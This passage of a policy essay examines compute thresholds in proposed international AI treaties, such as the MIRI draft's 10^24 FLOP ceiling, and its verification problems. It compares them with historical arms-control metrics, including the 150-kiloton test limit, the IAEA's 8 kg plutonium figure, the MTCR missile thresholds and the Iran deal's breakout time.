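The counting rules are strict. Operations on 8-bit numbers count in full even though the arithmetic is simpler, and 32-bit operations presumably count double. Large experiments to find the best training settings count as training if they change the model's parameters, whereas the European guidelines exclude failed experiments.

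The separate limit on post-training addresses existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of them, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could still stop large improvements. The reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used roughly 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than six times the limit.

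As written, the limit also applies to new models. A developer could spend 5 × 10^23 FLOP on pre-training but not another 2 × 10^23 on reasoning training, although the total would be well below 10^24. The definitions do not make clear whether several smaller rounds of post-training on one model are added together. Inspectors could refuse to approve a suspicious series of rounds if each used more than 10^22 FLOP, but smaller rounds would need no approval.

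The draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorization is trying to create superintelligence, so other states could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware without having to prove intent. This presumption would apply even to a harmless model trained with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler's reasoning about domestic law implies that training compute is much too crude a metric for such consequences. Scher and colleagues accept the false alarms because they think a single miss could lead to human extinction. Someone who thinks that risk is much lower has little reason to accept their ceiling, even if the number is well chosen.

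### Who could lower the ceiling

The technical office would propose changes to the thresholds, and an Executive Council would make the final decision. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. If waiting posed a security risk, the office's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

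Scher and colleagues regard the need for consensus as a protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes the limits harder to tighten. Suppose the director cuts the ceiling to 3 × 10^23 after an unexpected advance in training methods, and one of the two governments objects. A month later the ceiling returns to 10^24, even though the advance means it now permits more capable models. Keeping an emergency cut in force until both governments voted to lift it would avoid this, but it would also give the director much more power over the governments, which may be unwilling to share theirs.

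The evidence for a change would come mainly from models in the monitored band. The technical office could test them to see what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute, and could also check whether new ways of prompting make old models more capable. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly suggest using a broad set of capability tests to adjust the compute figure, though they reject capability tests as the main threshold because tests can miss unknown dangers. For example, if a score that used to take 10^25 FLOP now takes 4 × 10^24, officials could lower the ceiling by the same proportion. They would also want a large safety margin, because the tests are imprecise.

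This method works best for progress that developers declare. Under the MIRI draft, a monitored model may use only approved techniques, so its results would show little about a better technique that someone had discovered and kept secret. The draft therefore also restricts research into more capable general AI, and relies on interviews, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to uncover violations. Verifying a ban on research is harder than counting operations, but without the ban the ceiling would have to keep falling as techniques improved.

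### Checking another state's training runs

Each state would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities open to inspection. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check how installed chips were being used. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this workable for chips that inspectors know about, because a state can always switch them off and let others watch. They think finding hidden chips is harder, and that the difficulty depends on how high the ceiling is.

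The table combines their account of detection with training times from the MIRI draft, which assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. The times for 10^27 FLOP are a thousand times longer than those for 10^24 FLOP.

| Hidden cluster, in H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 4 months | A huge site that is difficult to conceal |
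| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3 years | Cooling towers visible to satellites |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | A 12-metre container |

With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would mainly have to look for clusters of 10,000 chips or more, which satellites can usually find. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in under two weeks, and the building housing it would look like an ordinary commercial building from above. The lower ceiling leaves a larger margin of safety for declared training but makes secret training much harder to rule out.

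The estimate of what satellites can find is based mostly on one program for recognising data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed the only four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that disguised a site might be able to hide more than 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips may have no traceable owner.

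### Warning and espionage

An agreement could also use a compute threshold to provide warning of large training runs instead of banning them. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a pact in which the United States and China could train models of any size but must declare any run above a set amount of compute and let the other side monitor it. He thinks this is feasible because a big run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished.

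Daley doesn't expect the metric to last, because inference compute and better training methods weaken its link to capability. He treats the threshold as a warning indicator that governments would have to revise or replace as the technology changed.

Monitoring also exposes secrets. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector may ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The answers can also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Even a monthly compute total might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments when combined with satellite images and hiring records.

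Daley describes how this can become a loop. A government that fears espionage restricts the data it provides, its rival becomes less certain of its compliance, and opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand more access. The demand increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that can detect a forbidden run in sparse data can also extract more secrets from it.

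He compares this to the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its figure on a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, not on seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

He proposes separating proof of compliance from everything else an inspector might learn, and letting the inspected state check what the inspectors kept. He admits that nobody has shown this would work against a rival government. The MIRI draft, by contrast, requires the technical office to pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, although it protects training data from copying and lets staff review it on site. A French or Indian developer would have to accept that both powers might see details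 of its work. The draft's reason is that neither power would trust an agreement it could not check for itself. That is probably true, but sharing this information would make it harder for other states to join.

Barnett, who works at MIRI and builds on its draft, identifies several ways training limits could become ineffective. Chips could spread too widely for governments to track, or models below the ceiling could become dangerous. A dangerous model might also exist before the agreement does. Governments would then have to monitor far smaller clusters, because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Even if the owner deleted the model, other states could not be sure that no copies remained. Barnett supports training limits, so he sees these weaknesses as a reason to act early, though a sceptic could cite them as grounds for doubting that a ceiling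 would hold for decades.

### One ceiling for unequal states

The ceilings in the comparison are single figures that apply to every country. The naval powers wrote their inequality into the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a ratio. An equal ceiling on training runs would leave much of the inequality between countries in place, but the agreement would not state it.

Under the MIRI draft, the owners of existing models could keep using them, no matter how much compute their training took. A country without a model above the ceiling could not train one. It could use models whose developers have published the parameters, but the best closed models would remain with their owners, mainly in the United States.

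The draft also caps each run without dividing the number of runs or chips among states. Suppose one country has a million H100s and another has 10,000. Neither may exceed 10^24 FLOP in a single run, but the first could complete a hundred permitted runs in the time the second needs for one, if inspectors approved them all. It could also serve a hundred times as many users. The Executive Council could limit the world's annual production of AI chips, but the draft has no formula for dividing them among states.

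Talent matters too, because a skilled team gets more from the same compute. The list of approved techniques might narrow this difference by holding everyone to the same methods above 10^22 FLOP. Decision-making would still be unequal, because an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve every larger run anywhere, while other governments could make suggestions or join debates by invitation. Scher and colleagues argue that the small council can act faster and better reflects the real distribution of power, and they allow for more members later.

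The leading country would also make sacrifices. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Daley's milder agreement has the same problem. If a temporary lead could become a lasting advantage, the leading country would have little reason to warn its rival, even though the rival would welcome the warning.

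How much these inequalities matter to a government depends partly on how dangerous it thinks advanced AI is. A government that believes any superintelligence would kill its citizens has a reason to accept an unfair ceiling, since having no ceiling would be worse for everyone. A government that expects advanced AI to bring mainly wealth and military power will see the same ceiling as a permanent disadvantage.

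Belfield's plan would reward states for accepting oversight. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would trigger risk assessments and tests instead of a ban. An international agency would certify each country's regulation, and only certified states could import the most advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. But the United States and its allies would run the largest training projects together, so other countries would get chips and benefits without equal control.

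A treaty could also give each state a share of the world's chips. The American diffusion rule of 2025 contained national allowances, though the United States set them unilaterally for other countries. Negotiators would have to decide what to base the shares on. Suppose one of two states has 80% of their combined chips and 20% of their combined population. Dividing by existing stock would give that state four times as much as the other, while dividing by population would give it a quarter as much.

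## When one number is enough

A national share of the world's chips would still be a single number, whichever basis the negotiators chose for it. Earlier attempts to limit ships, computers and soldiers suggest five conditions under which one number can carry a rule:

- Nobody can get the capability without the thing the metric counts, or find a substitute for it while the rule lasts.
- Others can observe the metric without learning too much else.
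- The parties are alike in whatever the metric leaves out, or one of them gets something elsewhere to make up for the difference.
- A wrong result is cheap, because crossing the threshold only starts an examination.
- Officials can revise the value as fast as the technology changes.

Battleship tonnage was easy to observe, but limiting it left navies free to compete in cruisers. Chip designers found substitutes for connection speed within weeks, and training compute works better as a trigger than as a cap. The conditions come from these cases, so the cases are a poor test of them. Limits on nuclear tests, fissile material and missiles are a better test, and there are also some theoretical reasons to expect each condition to matter.

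### Rules, standards and unmeasured work

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two ways of writing a law. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 90 km/h, lawmakers decide what is required before anyone acts. With a standard, such as "drive safely", a court decides afterwards, when it judges whether a particular driver met it. A rule usually takes more work to write because lawmakers have to work out the right number first, but a standard is harder to use because every driver has to guess what a court would decide.

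As an invented example, a rule might cost 100 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a standard might cost 10 to write and 4 each time. The rule is cheaper after 30 uses. An export office that answers thousands of questions a year reaches that point almost immediately, but two navies that compare their fleets once a decade would need 300 years. Diplomats have still liked numbers as much as export officials have, probably because a standard needs a court to decide what it means, and rival states rarely accept one. Without a court, each government would judge for itself whether the other had armed "reasonably".

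Kaplow also treats the choice between rules and standards as separate from the choice between simple and complex laws. A weighted index is a rule, however many terms its formula has, because its content is fixed before anyone builds a ship. Drafters who replace a single count with an index get a finer measure but none of the flexibility of a checklist.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) makes the case against relying on one measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time on curiosity and writing, which the tests don't cover. Factory workers paid by the piece may make more goods of lower quality, or neglect their machines. In the paper's model, the harder it is to measure the neglected work, the weaker the reward for the measured work should be, and sometimes a flat wage is best.

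For a threshold, a weaker reward means a lighter consequence, such as an examination instead of a ban. Their other remedy is to restrict the activities that compete for the worker's time. Diplomats do roughly the same thing when they add a limit on guns to a limit on tonnage.

The comparison with teaching makes arms control look somewhat better than it is. A teacher drops creative writing only for lack of time, but a state that has accepted a cap has money left over and may seek out weapons the cap doesn't measure in order to regain the strength it gave up.

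### Lines that rivals can find

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) asks how rivals settle on a limit when they can hardly talk to each other. When he asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place or time, many chose Grand Central Station at noon, because they expected the other person to think of it too. Similarly, two armies can both recognize "no gas" as a limit, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom, and an army that has crossed a limit of that kind has no obvious place to stop.

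Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find some support for this in history. In wartime, militaries have generally kept complete bans better than rules, such as those on submarines and bombing, that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. But the United States and the Soviet Union made several treaties with very complicated rules. Lamberth and Scharre explain this exception by noting that only two parties had to agree and that the treaties limited what each side built in peacetime.

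Simple wording can also be too narrow. Before 1914 the powers had outlawed gas released from projectiles, so Germany could claim to be following the rules when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The later ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem because it uses no metric and forbids lasers designed to blind people, whatever their power.

Schelling's argument therefore supports a limit of zero, or one based on a difference in kind, more than it supports other numerical limits. A limit of 150 kilotons is no more natural than one of 140. A round figure helps to end the bargaining, and once both sides have accepted it, each can see that reopening it would reopen the whole negotiation.

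### Monitoring that reassures and exposes

A limit of zero is the easiest to agree on but often the hardest to verify. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that one hidden bomb matters enormously if the limit is zero but very little if it is a hundred, so a rival needs much closer monitoring to trust the lower limit.

The model has two states, one that could arm and one that wants to know whether it has. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating not worth the risk. It also can't reveal so much about the first state's defences that the second would do better by attacking or by building up its own forces. A deal needs a level of monitoring that meets both requirements.

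The range of inspections that both sides can accept can disappear as a weapon becomes more valuable. In a simplified example, a state gains 10 if it arms secretly without being detected and loses 30 if a rival detects it. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 25%, since 0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 30. If the state can safely accept inspections with up to a 40% chance of detection, a deal is possible anywhere between 25% and 40%. If the weapon is instead worth 30, the rival needs a 50% chance of detection. The state still cannot go above 40%, so no deal is possible, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

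Governments can avoid the need for inspections by limiting something they can see from outside. Between the wars, the British Admiralty thought any large excess in warships "would be readily detected" without inspectors, and the naval treaties provided for none. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which British ministers feared would show how few stocks Britain had. France might then have doubted that Britain could keep its promise of help under the Locarno treaty.

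Better technology can also widen the gap. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty worked partly because American officials devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. The sensor could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the others.

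Coe and Vaynman explain which limits governments can agree to, but not which limits do any good. Negotiators who put visibility first will tend to pick a metric that outsiders can count, even if it is a weak proxy for danger.

### The 150-kiloton limit on underground tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was to take effect in March 1976. Neither side ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they would keep to it in the meantime.

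Test yield was a proxy for the size and quality of new warheads, and weapons designers could get round the limit by testing devices at reduced power and calculating how the full version would behave. The American W88 warhead, which entered service in the late 1980s, has a yield usually estimated at more than 450 kilotons, above the test limit. The limit made developing such warheads harder and less certain but did not stop it.

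Observing the yield was the worse problem. American seismologists measured the magnitude of the shock from thousands of kilometres away and converted it with a formula. For hard rock at the American site in Nevada, a common version was

magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

so a 150-kiloton test had a magnitude of about 5.7. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is older and colder, and absorbs less of the shock. There, the formula was closer to

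magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

and the same test had a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who put 6.1 into the Nevada formula would have read a lawful Soviet test as roughly 470 kilotons. One who allowed for half the difference between the sites would still have got about 260.

American analysts knew they needed a correction but argued for years about its size. The Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the Soviet Union observing the limit.

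Even with the right formula, individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test might be measured at anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. If Washington had protested every reading above 150, half of the lawful tests at the limit would have drawn a protest. If it had waited for a reading above 300, it would have caught a 200-kiloton test only about one time in eight.

The treaty required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of a few past tests, which would have corrected the formula. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the Reagan administration would not seek ratification until verification improved.

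Both governments put instruments at each other's test sites in 1988. A cable in a hole close to the explosion measured how fast the shock crushed the surrounding rock, which reduced the uncertainty in the estimated yield to about 30%. Flagging any estimate above 195 kilotons would then catch a 200-kiloton test more than half the time. Such measurements bring foreign technicians close to a secret device, so a 1990 protocol required precautions against picking up signals from the weapon. The protocol took effect that December, about seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

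The threshold worked less well because so much depended on it. Governments treated a reading of 200 kilotons as evidence that the other side had broken its promises, when they could have treated it as a reason to request a visit or data. The negotiators had partly foreseen this problem, and had agreed in 1974 that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

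The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, plans its work around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures include an allowance for losses during manufacture.

Fissile material passes the substitution test better than any other metric here, because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency has also hardly had to revise its threshold quantities since the 1970s, because the underlying physics is fixed, whereas computer chips keep improving. Better bomb designs can still reduce the amount of material needed.

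Critics mainly object that the values are too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued in 1995 that a skilled designer could make a small weapon with far less, and that the agency should cut its values by a factor of about eight.

Inspectors use the 8 kg figure to decide how often to visit and how large a discrepancy they should be able to find. A state that diverts 1 kg to a weapon has broken its agreement just as one that diverts 8 kg has. A figure that is somewhat too high therefore leads to too little inspection but does not make any diversion legal, so this criticism is much less serious than it would be if 8 kg were a cap that states could approach.

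Measurement error would also limit the usefulness of a lower value. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can account for it to within 1%, the ordinary error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so no one could tell from the annual accounts whether 8 kg was missing. A laboratory with 50 kg and the same accuracy would have an error of only half a kilogram, so a missing 8 kg would be obvious.

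Monthly accounts help at the large plant by reducing the error to about 7 kg a month. But a thief who takes 8 kg over a year removes less than 1 kg each month, which is well within that error. Inspectors therefore supplement the significant quantity, a single number, with cameras, seals and, in some plants, a permanent presence.

All of this concerns material that inspectors know about. Coe and Vaynman recount that Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States before the Gulf War. To find a secret plant, inspectors need access to places where a state also keeps its other secrets. In Iraq, these places later included the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and the office responsible for his personal safety.

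### Missiles of 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

In 1987 seven Western governments agreed on the Missile Technology Control Regime, a guideline for restricting exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest control covers any rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km, and members are supposed to refuse almost all such exports. The weight was meant to represent a fairly crude nuclear warhead, and the distance was meant to represent the scale of a war in a compact region.

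A missile is covered only if it meets both figures, so a designer can stay below them. The export version of Russia's Iskander has an advertised range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, while the Russian army's version flies much further. Buyers get a weaker weapon, as the members wanted, but they may be able to modify it later.

Range and payload are also partly interchangeable. China's M-11 had a stated range of 280 km with an 800 kg payload, and China maintained that it was outside the guideline. The United States replied that the missile would fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg payload. In 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by their inherent capability rather than their stated range. The two thresholds stayed the same, but officials now had to estimate how a missile would perform with a payload its manufacturer had never advertised.

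Other gaps required new thresholds. A chemical or biological warhead can weigh far less than 500 kg, so in the 1990s the members added a looser control on missiles with a range of at least 300 km, whatever their payload.

Drones were harder to deal with because the Missile Technology Control Regime's strictest control covered large reconnaissance and strike drones that met its range and payload thresholds, even though they are slow and easier to shoot down than missiles. Changing the text required the agreement of all 35 members, including Russia. In 2020 the United States announced that it would, on its own, treat drones slower than 800 km/h more leniently. Meanwhile, China, which never joined the regime, had been selling armed drones.

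Still, the regime is usually considered a modest success. Lamberth and Scharre cite it as an informal arrangement that worked without a binding treaty. Its members have also had less to disagree about than most parties to arms control agreements, because the guideline restricts their exports but not their own arsenals. The importing states did not negotiate the numbers.

### One year's warning from Iran

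In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the American negotiators had one figure in mind, a breakout time of about a year. Breakout time is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The negotiators wanted to lengthen it from two or three months so that other governments would have time to respond.

Inspectors cannot measure breakout time directly, so the Iran nuclear deal limited the factors that determine it. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. For 15 years, it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235 and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to that level. Separate provisions blocked the plutonium route to a bomb.

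The 300 kg stock limit allowed about 203 kg of uranium. At 3.67% enrichment, that much uranium contains 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. Iran would have had to enrich natural uranium to get the rest.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Making enough 90% uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,400 units from natural uranium, but only about 1,500 from uranium already at 3.67%. With 300 kg of 3.67% uranium in stock, Iran could make about a quarter of the bomb material from that stock and the rest from natural uranium, using about 4,400 units in total. At about 0.9 units a year each, 5,060 old centrifuges do around 4,550 units a year, so they would need about a year, as the first row of the table shows. The other rows relax one limit at a time.

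| Centrifuges | Stock at 3.67% | Approximate breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 | 300 kg | 12 months |
| 5,060 | 1,250 kg | 4 months |
| 19,000 | 300 kg | 3 months |

Iran had installed roughly 19,000 centrifuges before the 2015 nuclear deal. The deal had to limit both the centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium, because Iran could have built up a large stock even with fewer centrifuges, and a limit on the stock would not have required it to give up any machines. Newer models enrich uranium several times as fast, so the cap on centrifuges also had to specify the type.

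The negotiators used the one-year target privately as a weighted index but kept it out of the agreement, so Iran didn't have to accept the American formula and inspectors didn't have to apply it. Inspectors counted centrifuges and weighed cylinders of uranium instead. But the limits depended on each other, unlike separate limits on tanks and aircraft. If one had failed, the others would no longer have been enough to meet the one-year target.

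Critics objected that the calculation covered only known plants and would hold for only a limited time. President Obama conceded in 2015 that the breakout time would shrink almost to zero after about 13 years, as Iran brought in better centrifuges. His administration hoped that a decade of delay and inspection would still be worthwhile.

The limits were unequal because only Iran accepted any on its own programme. In return it received relief from sanctions, so the deal also depended on the other parties maintaining that relief, which centrifuge counts did not measure. The relief failed first. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions while inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the main nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed those limits in July 2019.

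### How much each condition matters

None of the four cases meets all five conditions, but some failures did more damage than others. Slow revision matters a great deal for drones but hardly at all for plutonium. A poorly chosen value is tolerable when it guides inspectors, as 8 kg does, but very harmful when each reading above it amounts to an accusation.

Substitution seems the hardest failure to fix with a better number. More accurate seismology did not stop designers from testing warheads at reduced yield. The usual fix is to add another limit, as the Iran nuclear deal did, but then the rule no longer depends on a single number.

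Poor observability delayed ratification of the test limit for well over a decade, yet both governments probably complied with it throughout. Observability is therefore hardly necessary for such a limit to hold. It may only affect how much the parties suspect each other.

### The argument that politics decides

A harsher view is that none of these conditions matters very much. In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), Colin Gray argued that rivals who might really go to war cannot agree on serious limits, while states that can agree on them don't need them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) takes up his case and mocks the idea that hostile states will limit the capabilities their aims depend on. It adds that the United States tends to go on observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If this is right, governments find a good metric when their relations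 are good enough that they want a limit, and no choice of metric can hold a government that wants to leave.

The best historical support comes from *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's comparison of arms agreements made between the world wars. It found no useful relationship between the amount of inspection and compliance. Germany evaded the Versailles treaty, which had the most elaborate inspections, while the naval powers broadly kept treaties that had none. Compliance depended on whether the parties had negotiated the terms or had them imposed.

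The most striking example is Turkey, which wanted to avoid naval races with Greece and the Soviet Union. The countries' ships and coasts were so different that nobody could work out a ratio. In protocols of 1930 and 1931, the governments gave up on measurement and promised six months' notice before ordering or laying down a new warship. These pacts outlasted the Washington system, which limited navies by tonnage. The Soviet pact ended in 1945, when Moscow's ambitions changed.

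According to the agency's study, the larger naval treaties also ended for political reasons. They depended on a shared wish to save money, and failed when Japan's leaders put empire first. Hitler accepted a limit of 35% of the British fleet in 1935 because he wanted to divide Britain from France and Germany would need years to build that many ships anyway.

Lamberth and Scharre reach a similar conclusion by comparing weapons. They find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. States have given up chemical weapons, for example, but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible and also more useful to them.

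### What politics does not explain

The finding about inspection is weaker than it looks. The victors imposed inspectors on Germany because they expected it to cheat, so the comparison cannot show how Germany would have behaved without them. The study's conclusion that the naval powers honoured their treaties is also hard to reconcile with the evidence of cheating on cruiser tonnage. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that spies could not detect small excesses, so some of the apparent compliance may have been undetected cheating.

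In the same years, and under nearly the same political conditions, the same great powers agreed to limit battleships but failed to agree on armies or aircraft. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to monitoring, since a battleship takes years to build in the open, while a factory can switch quickly from airliners to bombers. They make the same argument about the Cold War, when talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made silos easy to count.

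This evidence is good but not conclusive, because interest and observability favoured the same outcome in both cases. Relations between Washington and Moscow had also changed by 1972, and in the 1920s many people thought the battleship was becoming obsolete, while nobody thought the aeroplane was.

Political interest in an agreement also takes several forms. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for seeking one: disarmament, stability and advantage. It shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Two governments can want the same limit for opposite reasons. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that rivals have reached agreements in both tense and calm periods, and that a shared interest was sometimes not enough. According to a summary by New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues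 that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics can itself make a deal possible.

The sceptics' argument may be stronger for AI than it was for missiles. According to another article in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could protect itself from the other's weapons. A state that expects to win a lasting monopoly through AI has no such reason to accept limits, however well inspectors can count its computing operations.

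But metrics also affect politics. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency traces the naval ratio to unofficial reports of the Washington conference, since the chief delegates never used the idea in their debates. The ratio was a convenient way to describe some fleets, but by the 1930s American officers could hardly think about sea power without it. The Japanese public took it as a statement of racial inferiority, and it became one of Japan's reasons for leaving the treaty.

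Bad measurement can do similar harm. French intelligence regularly overestimated German violations in the 1920s, which made France less willing to revise the Treaty of Versailles while Germany was still a republic and seeking changes through diplomacy. American officers became convinced that Japan was secretly fortifying its Pacific islands, which foreign naval observers could not visit. The study found nothing in Japanese records to support this, but the suspicion had already helped persuade Americans that Japan would not keep any treaty it signed.
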